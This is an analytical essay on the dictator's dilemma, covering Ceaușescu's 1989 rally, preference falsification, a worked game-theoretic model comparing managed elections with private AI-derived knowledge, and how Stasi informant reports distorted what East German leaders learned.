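# The dictator's information problem and whether AI can replace informants

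## What does a feared ruler need to know, and why is it hard to learn?

A ruler who governs by fear has trouble finding out what is happening in the country. Subjects who expect punishment for criticism keep quiet or cheer, and officials who expect to lose their posts for reporting bad news leave it out. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. Rulers have tried to work around it with secret informants, managed elections, complaints offices and some tolerated protest, and more recently with software that analyzes and sorts what people write and do.

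The usual illustration is the last speech of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader of Romania. Protests began in the western city of Timișoara on 16 December 1989, and by the morning of 21 December the regime had lost control there. Ceaușescu responded by calling a mass rally in the centre of Bucharest, to be broadcast live on radio and television. According to *21 decembrie 1989* (Hall, 2009), a chapter from a doctoral dissertation on the revolution, the party brought in almost 100,000 workers, hand-picked from the capital's major factories, and they began with the customary chants of support. A few minutes into the speech, a disturbance in the crowd made Ceaușescu stop in mid-sentence. The country heard screams and shouts of "Down with Ceausescu!" and saw his stunned face before the broadcast was cut. It resumed about three minutes later, and Ceaușescu announced a rise in the minimum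 wage and in pensions and finished his speech. That afternoon demonstrations spread through the main cities of Transylvania, and within four days he and his wife Elena were dead.

Ceaușescu knew about Timișoara, since he held the rally in response to it, but he seems not to have known how people in Bucharest felt about him. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes him as "apparently oblivious of his unpopularity". The "apparently" is needed because the evidence is his decision to hold the rally and the look on his face. He had some reason to expect support, because in August 1968 tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square when he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia.

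What started the disturbance is still in dispute. Some accounts credit hecklers among the workers, and others a firecracker. Hall leans towards tear gas, which the security forces used against demonstrators trying to enter the square. If Hall is right, we learn less from the episode about the hand-picked workers than people usually suppose, and more about the officials. Transcripts of police radio traffic suggest that large groups were already shouting slogans at the approaches to the square before the rally began, so some of Ceaușescu's own police knew more about the mood of the city than he did, judging by his decision to go ahead.

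### The dictator's dilemma and preference falsification

The name "dictator's dilemma" comes from the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. Wintrobe starts from the one thing a dictator's power cannot obtain, his subjects' minds. A dictator cannot use threats or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or only because he demands it. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending Nero every prize they had for the instrument. He gave their delegates the first audience of the day and invited them to dinner, where some begged him to sing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened. The story involves no threats, and it shows that favours can distort a ruler's information as thoroughly as fear does.

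The dilemma is an argument in three steps. The more threatened people feel, the less they will say that might displease the ruler. He then knows less about what they think, and this makes him less secure. A dictator who gains power therefore also gains, in Wintrobe's words, "more reason" to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues report that many scholars would treat the link between repression and ignorance as axiomatic, but they question whether repression leaves the ruler less secure, since the police who frighten people into silence can also put down a revolt. They build a formal model to work out which effect is stronger. Other writers use the name more loosely, for the uncertainty alone, as did Wintrobe (2001) when he summed up the dilemma as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has.

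Xenophon made this observation long before it had a name. His *Hiero*, written in the fourth century BC, is an imaginary conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Simonides supposes that a tyrant must enjoy what he hears, because everyone praises him and no one insults him to his face. Hiero replies that silence does not comfort him because he knows the silent think badly of him, and that praise is worth little when he suspects flattery. He adds that the people who most pretend to love a tyrant are the ones who most often plot against him. Unlike Wintrobe's dictator, Hiero is sure that people hate him, but he cannot tell which of the people who seem friendly are conspirators.

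In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which he would express in a secret ballot, from his public preference, which he conveys to others. Kuran calls it preference falsification when someone conveys a public preference that differs from his private one. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of betraying his own view. He ignores the fate of the country, because one voice among millions will hardly alter it. The rewards of joining a side grow with the number of people already on it. A regime that most people privately detest can therefore look unshakeable for years, then lose its support very fast once a small shock brings the first few opponents into the open and makes it easier for others to follow.

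The definition can also apply where there is no secret police. In an interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk, Kuran applied the same idea to Brexit and to the election of Donald Trump. The cases in the 1989 article, however, are revolutions, and they show that even rulers can be ignorant of what their subjects think. Louis XVI regarded the French middle class as his strongest base of support shortly before it became the backbone of the revolt. In June 1978, seven months before he fled, the Shah of Iran still took the demonstrators for a fanatical fringe. That spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, had privately told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. These cases show that the opposition can be as badly informed as the ruler, but they don't show how often rulers misjudge their subjects, because Kuran picked revolutions that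 were surprises.

### Frightened subjects and frightened officials

A frightened worker hides his opinions because he could be arrested or lose his job, while a frightened provincial governor hides facts, such as a failed harvest or a strike, that the ruler may blame him for. Economists call the governor's case a principal-agent problem because the ruler depends on someone who acts on his behalf, knows more than he does and has his own reasons to distort the report.

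Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other. A ruler who stops jailing people for grumbling may hear more from the workers, but the governor will still send in a glowing report. A second team of inspectors may catch the governor misreporting, but the workers will be no franker with the inspectors than they were with him. The errors can also add up. A governor who asks the workers whether they are content will be told that they are, and may then exaggerate their answer before passing it on.

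Rulers make the problem with officials worse by how they choose them. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research on how such regimes work, Egorov and Sonin (2024) find that dictators end up "almost as a rule" in an informational vacuum, among loyal and incompetent subordinates. They say the ministries, advisory bodies and intelligence services that gather and sift information in a democracy fail to do so under a dictator, and are often set up to do the opposite. Romania fits this description. Hall thinks it highly likely that the rally was Ceaușescu's own idea and that the party's top committee, docile as usual, did not dare contradict him.

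Rulers can also be caught off guard because they misjudge what they already know. The 1959 uprising in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, largely surprised the Chinese leadership. Mao Zedong knew about discontent in other Tibetan areas but did not believe it would spread to Lhasa, and it isn't clear that better informants would have helped.

### Public discontent, individual opponents and the conduct of officials

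So far "what is going on" has stood for several things that a ruler might want to know, and they are worth separating.

One thing a feared ruler needs to know is how discontented the public is, where, and over what. In 1953 the leaders of East Germany had too little warning of a workers' revolt that reached fourteen of the country's fifteen provinces. The case comes from the political scientist Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*, a 2023 book on how communist Bulgaria and China kept track of dissent. To head off such a revolt, a government needs to know roughly how many people are angry and whether the cause is wages, prices or the party itself, but it doesn't need their names. It can then make concessions or get troops ready.

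A ruler needs names when the danger comes from particular people. In April 1999 some 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, gathered outside the leadership compound in central Beijing. They had coordinated by email and on online bulletin boards, and Dimitrov reports that the gathering surprised both the police ministry and the state security ministry. Even a perfect survey of opinion in Beijing would not have revealed that it was coming. Opponents may also be much closer to the ruler, and knowing about them may not be enough to stop them. In the summer of 1989 Todor Zhivkov, the Bulgarian leader, knew that members of his own Politburo were plotting to remove him, but they still removed him in November.

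A feared ruler also needs to know what officials are really doing, including whether the factory met its target, whether the food reached the shops, and whether the local police take bribes. According to the news outlet Babel, intimidated officials gave Ceaușescu invented figures for economic growth, and he was surprised when *Newsweek* asked him about empty shelves in August 1989. The ruler's interests partly coincide with those of ordinary people here, since both may want to know who is stealing food.

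A source that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. People may answer a truly anonymous opinion survey honestly because nobody can trace their answers, but for the same reason the survey cannot identify a conspirator. An informant inside a dissident circle can report who attends and what they are planning, but a dozen dissidents are not a representative sample of the nation, so the ruler cannot tell from their conversation how widespread disloyalty is. A letter complaining that a village head has pocketed the relief money is good evidence about the village head, but it reveals little about how the village regards the regime, and people who have given up on the regime may not bother to write.

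Finding opponents can also make it harder for a ruler to learn what the public thinks. If he uses what people say to decide whom to arrest, everyone else learns to say less.

### Vertical and horizontal information

It also matters who else finds out. Vertical information travels up to the ruler and concerns subjects or officials, while horizontal information spreads among subjects, who learn about one another's discontent. Kuran's argument explains why a ruler would want only the vertical kind. Many people stay quiet because they believe most others are content or too scared to act. If they learn otherwise, speaking out becomes less dangerous for each of them.

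The live broadcast from Bucharest provided both kinds within seconds. Ceaușescu learned that people would shout him down, and millions of Romanians learned it with him. Hall grants that nobody can know how much seeing his face influenced viewers, and the revolt was already under way in the west of the country. But protest clearly spread and grew bolder after the broadcast, and state television evidently saw the danger, because it showed the speech again that evening with loyal chants dubbed over the commotion.

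Dimitrov builds much of his theory on the difference between public and private channels of information. Competitive elections, street protests and a freer press can all show a ruler how much discontent there is, but they also show everyone else, and opponents can use the knowledge to coordinate. Communist governments therefore invested in private channels. Party departments, state security and journalists compiled reports for the leadership. Dimitrov records, for example, that the Bulgarian state news agency issued secret and top-secret bulletins. He also argues that the public channels exist mainly to make the government look responsive. This is a strong claim, and it conflicts with a good deal of recent research that treats elections and protests as real sources of information for rulers.

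*Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the field by Talgatova (2026), describes Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts's finding that Chinese censors give priority to removing posts linked to collective action, rather than treating all criticism alike. A government that does this can keep reading complaints while making it harder for the people complaining to find each other. But later studies found that censors also remove attacks on the party's right to rule, even when nobody is organising anything.

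### Volunteered and extracted information

Dimitrov also sorts information by how the state obtains it. People provide some of it voluntarily, for instance by sending in complaints or denouncing corrupt officials. The state extracts the rest through informants and surveillance, typically without people's knowledge. Dimitrov gives an example of the second kind from April 2005, when anti-Japanese demonstrators in Beijing were using text messages to organise a march for 1 May. The police sent a text to every mobile phone registered in the city, warning against rumours and illegal marches, and the march did not take place. Dimitrov, who cites the message from personal experience, took it as a sign that the police could read the organisers' texts, though it did not say so.

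People volunteer information when they believe that speaking is safe and worth the trouble, so what they volunteer tends to cover what the regime lets them complain about. Extracting information does not require their trust, but it works only if they let something slip, and Gehlbach and colleagues assume that under heavy repression people censor themselves even in private conversation with old acquaintances. Extraction has also traditionally required many officials to listen, and they, like the governor, have reasons to shade their reports.

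For Dimitrov, information has to be accurate, detailed and something the ruler can act on. Raw material such as intercepted letters meets that standard only after a trained analyst has used it to answer a question. When all of this works, rulers can be well informed. In 1983 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, forecast that the small peace movement protected by the Protestant church would grow and that new groups would form around the environment and human rights. The forecast proved extremely accurate, but the Stasi was unable to stop these developments.

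The simplest way for a ruler to get around frightened subjects and officials is to listen in person, as the caliph Haroun al-Rashid did in legend when he went out at night in disguise to hear what people said in the taverns. Dimitrov dismisses this as impractical, since one man can hear very little of a country. AI analysis of messages, posts and movements could in principle monitor the whole country at once. A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read, classify and summarise more, could take over much of the sorting from analysts. If that works, a ruler would depend less on frightened people to speak up and on frightened officials to pass on what they heard.

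## When does not knowing endanger the ruler?

A ruler can be safe without knowing what his subjects think if he has enough force and uses it whenever he is in doubt. He can also be safe if he rules so mildly that applause is usually sincere. He is in danger between these extremes, when people are too frightened for anyone to trust their applause but force is still too burdensome to use on every suspicion. In a February 2025 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Gehlbach and colleagues built a model that shows where this danger begins and ends. The model is simple enough to work through by hand and, with one addition, also shows what a ruler would gain from an AI system that revealed his subjects' feelings only to him.

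### The players and their moves

The model has two players, a ruler who wants to keep power and an opposition that wants to take it. Each values holding power at 1. The ruler is either popular or unpopular with ordinary citizens. Neither player knows which, and both start with the same estimate, p, of the probability that he is popular.

The game opens with a public display of feeling, such as a rally, which the ruler and the opposition both see. A popular ruler always sees support. An unpopular ruler sees support with probability q, because people pretend, and otherwise sees open discontent. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces before any uprising starts. The opposition sees his decision and chooses whether to challenge him, which lowers its payoff by k. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

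A ruler who mobilises always survives, but mobilising uses up some of the value of his power, and π is the value that remains. A ruler who survives without mobilising gets 1, and one who falls gets 0. A payoff of 0.5 from mobilising therefore means that the ruler is certain to keep power but loses half its value, not that he has a 50% chance of survival.

In the model, repression raises both q and π. It raises q because people who fear punishment are more likely to feign support, an effect Gehlbach and colleagues base on Kuran's idea of preference falsification. It raises π because a ruler who already has a large security force on the payroll can put down trouble more cheaply than one who has to call up conscripts who may not be loyal.

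When discontent is open, the ruler's decision is easy. Only an unpopular ruler ever sees open discontent, so he knows he is unpopular and mobilises, and the opposition stays at home. Apparent support is harder to interpret.

### How much apparent support is worth

Suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, and imagine 1,000 rulers in this position. Half of them are popular, and all 500 see support. Of the 500 who are unpopular, 300 see support and 200 see discontent. Support therefore greets 800 rulers, of whom 500 deserve it, and the probability that a ruler who sees support is really popular is 500/800, or 0.625. The general formula is

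p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If nobody pretends, q is 0 and the formula gives 1, so applause proves that the ruler is popular. If everybody pretends, q is 1 and the formula gives back p, so applause is no evidence of popularity. The ruler and the opposition can both do this calculation and reach the same belief.

The opposition compares its chance of winning with the cost of trying, k. Against a ruler who has not mobilised, it wins if he is unpopular, so it stays at home only when the probability that he is unpopular is no higher than k. If k is 0.3, it must be at least 70 percent sure that he is popular. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that p is below 1 − k, so the opposition would challenge an unmobilised ruler without any news. Among our 1,000 rulers, the 500 popular ones can hide about 214 unpopular ones among them before the popular share of that group drops below 70 percent.

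When repression is light and at most 214 of the 500 unpopular rulers see support (a q of up to about 0.43), the ruler faces no dilemma. The opposition finds the applause convincing enough to stay at home, and the ruler doesn't need to mobilise. He may not know that he is unpopular, but this does him no harm.

Once q passes 0.43, the opposition will challenge any ruler who has not mobilised. A ruler who mobilises gets π, though he may not have needed to. If he gambles on not mobilising, he survives only if the applause was sincere, so his expected payoff is the belief worked out above. He therefore gambles if that belief is at least as high as π. With q at 0.6 and π at 0.5, the belief is 0.625, so he gambles. The opposition, betting that the applause was insincere, wins in three cases out of eight. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceaușescu among the rulers who gambled this way and lost.

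With still more repression, applause is weaker evidence of support and force costs less. At a q of 0.9, the ruler's belief falls to 0.526, and if π has risen to 0.8, he mobilises every time. He knows less about his people than any of the other rulers, but he is in no danger of losing power. His ignorance only makes him pay to mobilise against revolts that nobody was planning.

Wintrobe's claim that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid therefore holds for only part of the range. A ruler who is likely enough to be popular at the outset skips the gamble, because force is already the better choice by the time repression is heavy enough to make the opposition doubt that public support for him is sincere.

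### The best managed election

An unpopular ruler who gambles loses power because the opposition doesn't believe the applause is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dilemma stems largely from the opposition's beliefs. They identify semicompetitive elections, which the ruler manages but can still lose, as a way to change those beliefs.

The reasoning comes from a courtroom example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor can design the investigation but must report whatever it finds. His best design incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty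 as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 percent of all defendants. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor rigged the investigation and still cannot do better than to follow its results.

The ruler can rig an election in the same way. Under the best design, a popular ruler always wins, and an unpopular one wins as often as possible while the opposition still believes in victories. In the example, 500 popular rulers and 300 unpopular ones have seen support. All the popular ones win, and 214 of the unpopular ones can again win with them, so an unpopular ruler gets a false victory with probability 214/300, or about 0.71. The winners make up 714 of the 800, so a ruler who has seen support survives with probability 0.893, against 0.625 if he gambles without an election. In general, his probability of survival with the election is the belief that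 he is popular divided by 1 − k.

The remaining 86 unpopular rulers lose the vote and fall. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that these rulers cannot mobilise afterwards, arguing that a ruler can hardly keep power after losing an election he may have rigged. They cite Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile. A victory is persuasive because the ruler could have lost. Real rulers decide which opponents may stand and in which cities observers may work, rather than setting a rate of false victories directly. These choices determine how closely the result follows what people want.

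A harsher regime gains less from an election. At a q of 0.9, 450 unpopular rulers see support, but the opposition will still tolerate only 214 of them among the winners. The chance of victory is 714/950, or 0.752, which is lower than the 0.8 from mobilising, so the ruler doesn't hold one. Gehlbach and colleagues note that this would explain why highly repressive autocracies seem to hold such elections less often. They also offer a second explanation, that ideology or geopolitics kept some rulers from allowing real competition. In Ceaușescu's Romania, only "national front" candidates could stand in elections.

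In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the ruler does not know whether he is popular when he calls the vote. He learns the result along with everyone else and gains only from having chosen to hold it. The model is therefore much less vulnerable to an objection that Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024) raise in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*. They call it illogical to argue that a dictator holds elections to signal his popularity, since that knowledge is scattered among the citizens and he does not have it to reveal. The objection applies to models such as the one in Egorov and Sonin's *Elections in Non-Democracies* (2021), where the incumbent knows how popular he is and holds a fair election to prove it.

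### What a private signal would add

AI analysis of messages and behaviour would instead give the ruler a signal that the opposition cannot see. An online appendix to the article adds a private signal of this kind, of varying accuracy. The payoffs already given are enough to solve the extreme case, in which the ruler knows for certain whether he is popular and the opposition knows that he knows. The figures below for this case are from an independent calculation, not from Gehlbach and colleagues. Real surveillance makes mistakes, so these figures describe the best the ruler could hope for.

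A ruler who knows he is popular has nothing to fear from a challenge. He never mobilises, and he gets 1.

A ruler who knows he is unpopular wants to appear popular. If all such rulers mobilised their troops, keeping troops in barracks would prove that a ruler was popular, and the opposition would leave him alone. Each unpopular ruler would then do better not to mobilise. If none of them mobilised, the opposition would learn nothing from seeing troops in barracks and would challenge them all, so they would do better to mobilise. In equilibrium, therefore, an unpopular ruler sometimes mobilises and sometimes bluffs by keeping his troops in barracks, and the opposition sometimes challenges a ruler who has not mobilised.

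The opposition is willing to go either way when exactly 70 percent of the unmobilised rulers are popular. With 500 popular rulers this again means 214 unpopular ones, who are now bluffing. An unpopular ruler is willing to go either way when a bluff is worth the same to him as mobilising, so the opposition must leave an unmobilised ruler alone with probability π. The unpopular ruler gets π whichever he does. The average payoff after apparent support is therefore

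belief + (1 − belief) × π.

When q is 0.6 and π is 0.5, this is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.813. When q is 0.9 and π is 0.8, it is 0.526 + 0.474 × 0.8, or about 0.905.

| Ruler's payoff after apparent support (p = 0.5, k = 0.3) | q = 0.6, π = 0.5 | q = 0.9, π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on the applause | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| Mobilise | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Best managed election, no mobilisation | 0.893 | 0.752 |
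| Perfect private knowledge, no election | 0.813 | 0.905 |

Private knowledge helps the ruler in both columns, but in the first an election helps more. If he knows how popular he is, he can mobilise when he needs to and save the cost when he is popular. He cannot credibly share this knowledge with the opposition, because he would claim to be popular whatever his system had found. An election victory is public, and he could have lost, so it can keep the opposition at home even when he is unpopular.

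The comparison depends on what happens to an unpopular ruler. Private knowledge is worth π to him, and the election is worth his chance of a false victory, which is 0.71 in the milder regime and 0.48 in the harsher one. Private knowledge is better when he loses little by using force and nobody believes public applause. The election is better when he loses a lot by using force and people are still fairly frank.

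In the harsher regime, information makes the ruler slightly less secure. An uninformed ruler always mobilises and never falls. An informed one sometimes bluffs, the opposition challenges a fifth of the bluffs, and he loses power about 4.5 percent of the time. He is still better off on average because he saves so much on troops.

The ruler also doesn't need perfect knowledge to get these payoffs. Suppose his system is always right when he is popular but sometimes wrongly reassures him when he is unpopular. In the milder regime, it could make this mistake up to 71 percent of the time without lowering his average payoff, because rulers who are unpopular without knowing it take the place of some who would have bluffed. A higher error rate would lower his average payoff.

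*A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021) is more pessimistic about private information. In this earlier model, seeing the bad news it censors cannot raise the government's expected payoff. The difference seems to come from what the government needs. In the earlier model, it needs citizens to act as it wishes, and without repression they do so only if they believe things are going well. In the later one, a popular ruler survives a challenge whether or not anyone believed he was popular, and all the gain from private knowledge depends on this assumption. The assumption is generous, because a failed uprising can do a lot of damage. In the first column of the table, the opposition challenges even a popular ruler half the time when he relies on private knowledge, and never after he wins an election.

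### Choosing how repressive to be

So far the ruler could not change how repressive his regime was. Gehlbach and colleagues also let him choose, up to a limit set by factors such as state capacity and available technology. They find that elections can lead him to choose either more or less repression. Of these two results, the abstract of the published article mentions only that managing information "can allow for more rather than less repression".

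Three invented regimes, again with p at 0.5 and k at 0.3, show how both can happen. The payoffs in this table, also calculated independently, are averages taken before the public display, so they include the cases of open discontent in which the ruler has to mobilise.

| Ruler's average payoff | Mild (q = 0.42, π = 0.2) | Middling (q = 0.6, π = 0.5) | Harsh (q = 0.9, π = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No election or private knowledge | 0.768 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
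| Managed election available | 0.768 | 0.814 | 0.800 |
| Perfect private knowledge | 0.768 | 0.750 | 0.900 |

Without elections, a ruler who lacks the means to build the harsh regime stays mild, because the middling regime would make him lose the opposition's trust in the applause without making force easy to use. With elections he can repair that trust, so he moves up to the middling regime, and elections have made him more repressive. If he also has the means to build the harsh regime, he builds it without elections but settles for the middling one with them, so elections have made him less repressive. Gehlbach and colleagues prove more generally that elections go with more repression when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build. When it is easy, elections go with less repression or leave it unchanged, given a technical condition on how fear and force grow together.

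Private knowledge favours the harsh regime. Once the opposition has stopped believing the applause, the informed ruler's average payoff is p + (1 − p)π, which does not depend on q. He knows the truth however many people pretend, so he no longer has to weigh the benefits of a stronger police force against losing information. That trade-off was the only restraint that Wintrobe's dilemma placed on a dictator.

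But monitoring can also frighten people into silence. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a model in which better surveillance leads people to censor themselves more, if tolerance and punishments stay the same. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after the June 2013 disclosures about American online surveillance, which is one piece of evidence for this effect. The model also predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, because Russia's newer filtering system monitors more closely.

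Surveillance of this kind could hurt a mild ruler even if it worked perfectly. Suppose he installs a system that tells him exactly how popular he is, and word of it raises q from 0.42 to 0.6 while his police remain as weak as before. His average payoff drops from 0.768 to 0.600 because his opponents, whose belief that the applause was sincere had kept him safe, no longer believe it.

### Do elections convince the people who might revolt?

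For the model to hold, an election victory must discourage people who would otherwise have challenged the ruler. *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026) reports a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Russian voters, in which news of high turnout increased trust in the government and news of low turnout reduced it. Government supporters and people who believed the elections were honest accounted for the effect. This does not refute the model, because opponents might still distrust the government but conclude from the turnout that a revolt would fail. However, it gives little direct support to the idea that elections discourage opponents.

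Fraud can also lose a ruler support, an effect the model leaves out. In the model, everyone has already allowed for the fraud, and no one thinks worse of the ruler for it. *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support* (Reuter and Szakonyi, 2020) reports another survey experiment, carried out after Russia's 2016 elections, in which voters withdrew their support from ruling-party candidates who committed fraud. The effect was especially large among the regime's strong supporters, who were more likely to have thought the elections fair.

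Popularity in the model is also fixed before anyone votes. *Endogenous Popularity* reports that, in experiments in four Russian surveys, information about Vladimir Putin's popularity could significantly change respondents' support for him. Further tests, using a technique that conceals individual answers to a sensitive question, indicated that the changes were genuine. If so, a managed victory can create some of the support it appears to measure, and a poor result can reduce support. The model would then understate both what a ruler can gain and what he risks by holding an election.

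I find the assumption about the count harder to accept than any of these. <br>

Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that their prosecutor cannot distort or conceal his findings, and the ruler's election works only under the same restriction. An autocrat who controls the electoral commission can change a bad result overnight. If the opposition expects him to, it learns nothing from a victory, and he again faces the gamble at 0.625. The election is worth holding only if something he cannot undo that night might expose a defeat, such as observers with their own copies of the local counts.

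### Fear without force, partial popularity and disloyal officials

In the model, repressiveness determines both fear and force, but in practice a government can have one without the other. It may terrify people who answer surveys and still lack troops who would fire on a crowd. In that case q is high, π is low, and the ruler may gamble on public approval that is almost worthless as evidence of support. An AI system that people know about could push a regime in this direction, since it can add to fear without adding reliable troops. In a 2022 conference abstract, Gehlbach and colleagues argued that the dilemma disappears if the dictator can adjust punishment to produce whatever level of self-censorship he likes.

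The model also treats popularity as all or nothing. A real ruler may be popular in the countryside and hated in the capital, and he can send troops to one city without mobilising everywhere. Knowing where people are angry, and about what, would let him use less force or make a concession instead, an option the model's ruler lacks. The calculation above therefore probably understates the value of private knowledge.

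The model of Gehlbach and colleagues has no officials, so it cannot produce a fall like that of Zhivkov, whose own Politburo removed him. The ruler sees the crowd for himself, and when he mobilises troops, they obey. Gehlbach and colleagues do mention research on a "punisher's dilemma", in which a greater threat forces the ruler to pay his agents more to put it down, so his threat to use force may not be credible. Leventoğlu and colleagues include other members of the elite, whom the dictator depends on and who may stage a coup. They also separate his strength from his popularity and assume that he knows more about his strength than anyone else does. A strong ruler whom others believe to be weak but popular may then hold an election to show his strength. This could not happen in the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, where the opposition knows exactly how much he would lose by using force.

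## What do informants tell a ruler, and what do they cost?

Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler sees the crowd himself. Real rulers have relied heavily on informants, who secretly report to the state on the people they live or work among. But a ruler rarely meets an informant. The informant talks to a police officer, who writes a report that other officials shorten and pass up. A ruler who turns to informants because his officials hide bad news therefore depends on another set of officials.

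This process is unusually well documented for the Stasi, because its archives opened after East Germany dissolved in 1990. The BStU, the German agency that looked after the files, counts more than 91,000 full-time employees by 1988, along with 189,000 informants, or about one informant for every 85 of the country's 16 million people. Even with the files open, historians took years to settle the number of informants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that they had put it at 174,000 for 1989 until Helmut Müller-Enbergs counted again. He also found that 620,000 people had worked undercover for the Stasi at some time in its history.

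These people did different jobs. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, lists several categories, including informants who reported generally on East German society and collaborators who helped keep operations secret. The total therefore includes people who may have reported little or nothing.

Stasi informants covered all three things a feared ruler wants to know. They reported fellow citizens' political opinions, spied on dissidents and described production problems in factories, according to *Political Epistemics* (Glaeser 2010), a sociologist's study of the Stasi's campaign against East Berlin's peace and civil rights groups in the 1980s. Glaeser interviewed former officers and dissidents, but he found only three informants from these groups who would talk to him. For others he used published interviews, a biography and the files. His account of informants' motives rests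 on six people. He chose them because they spied on dissidents, and they were not typical of the Stasi's 189,000 informants.

### Recruiting Monika Häger

Stasi officers had quotas for recruiting informants, much as factories in a planned economy had quotas for output. An officer's career depended on the two or three informants who were any good, but several officers told Glaeser that, to keep their rolls full, they also wasted time on informants who were useless from the start.

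The Stasi's directives treated belief in socialism as the best basis for recruiting informants, and its officers agreed. Informants who had been blackmailed did the minimum and often gave themselves away on purpose to escape. Those who wanted money or revenge worked harder, but they had aims of their own. Believers were hard to use in the groups that worried the Stasi most, because anyone would have suspected a model party member who suddenly took up pacifism. Officers tried to win over existing activists instead and, by their own account, failed completely. They had more success with outsiders who could plausibly join, since the groups were open to newcomers. Such a person needed free evenings, an undemanding job and a convincing reason for having fallen out with the party.

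Monika Häger was a nearly ideal informant. She had grown up in an orphanage, believed in the party and felt honoured when the Stasi approached her. She worked for a publishing house, where her responsibilities included paper kits for making toy weapons, so her cover story was that she had refused to continue this work on pacifist grounds. The party officially expelled her, on the understanding that it would secretly take her back. She then joined a group called Women for Peace and appeared in the files as "Karin Lenz".

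### One informant's reports, February 1984

In the winter of 1983–84 the Stasi jailed two of the group's founders, Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe, for six weeks. They had met a peace activist from New Zealand who wanted to write about the group, and had told almost none of the other members. Some of the others felt the two had put them at risk without asking. Häger and other informants reported the quarrel, and the Stasi decided to make it worse. In mid-February it put an anonymous letter in the members' mailboxes that accused the founders of leading arrogantly. Glaeser thinks Häger probably helped write it.

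On 14 February Häger discussed the letter with three other members in one of their flats. Two days later her handler, a Lieutenant Jäger, reported that everyone there had broadly agreed with it and that the three women wanted to confront Bohley and Poppe. He added that his source thought the letter would probably deepen the divisions in the group. Häger had probably written part of the letter she was assessing, and she had pushed the conversation along by remarking that the group was at "ground zero". Both she and Jäger stood to gain if the operation worked, and a superior reading his report would have thought that it was working.

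The good news lasted less than two weeks. On 24 February Häger talked to Poppe, and Jäger reported the next day that Poppe seemed unsure what to make of the letter but had been angry enough to burn it. On 27 February a microphone in the flat of another member, Bettina Rathenow, recorded her telling Poppe that the wording showed that the letter was a Stasi forgery. At a larger meeting the same day, most of the group came to agree. The women decided to spend more time together to get to know each other better, and one of them suggested a weekly trip to the sauna.

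Jäger's report on the meeting included all of this, even Poppe's joke that "women sweat for peace". Most of the facts had reached the file, but Jäger added the interpretation. The Stasi took the outings for an attempt by the women to find out which of them were friends and which were enemies. Jäger closed with his source's estimate that Bohley and Poppe no longer seemed so firmly in charge, which let him claim some success for an operation that had failed. Glaeser concludes that the letter strengthened the friendships it was meant to destroy.

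Reports lost more detail at later stages. Glaeser suggests putting a small number after the verb "report" to show how many people a piece of news has passed through. An informant who describes what she saw gives the first report, her handler gives the second, and an analyst who summarises several handlers' reports gives the third. If she heard it from someone else, every number goes up by one. Recordings also lost detail, because the eavesdropping department usually typed up summaries rather than full transcripts.

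### Why so much material produced so little understanding

The Stasi had a theory about dissidents before it had any evidence from informants. It held that there could be no genuine opposition under socialism, so anyone who seemed to be in opposition must be acting under Western influence. Handlers asked questions designed to fill in the details of this theory. Directives told officers to look into the causes of dissent, but the only causes they allowed for were enemy influence and officials' poor execution of the party's policies. Officers could not ask whether the policies themselves were turning people into dissidents.

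Three of the informants Glaeser describes, Xaver Aichinger, Lothar Pawliczak and Lutz Nagorski, tried to raise this question. They told their handlers that the activists wanted to reform socialism and were no danger to the country. Many handlers refused to discuss it. Others listened, partly to keep a valuable informant happy, but left it out of their reports. Peter Wagner, a former officer, explained what would have happened "had I written up exactly what my informants told me". His superiors would have said that the informant lacked a firm class standpoint and that Wagner had done a poor job of educating him.

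A larger network would therefore not have helped much. Comparing reports from thousands of informants should cancel out many of their mistakes if the mistakes are independent, but the handlers all adjusted their reports in the same direction. Officers far from the street saw many reports that agreed with one another and with the theory, so they became more confident in it.

The party's leaders had also weakened the sources that might have contradicted it. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany from 1971, closed an institute for opinion research, and the party routinely ignored surveys by an institute that studied young people. Glaeser writes that the leaders rightly distrusted the party's own reports because they glossed over problems. That left the Stasi as the last source of reliable information about the country, though its officers said that gathering this information was a job for sociologists.

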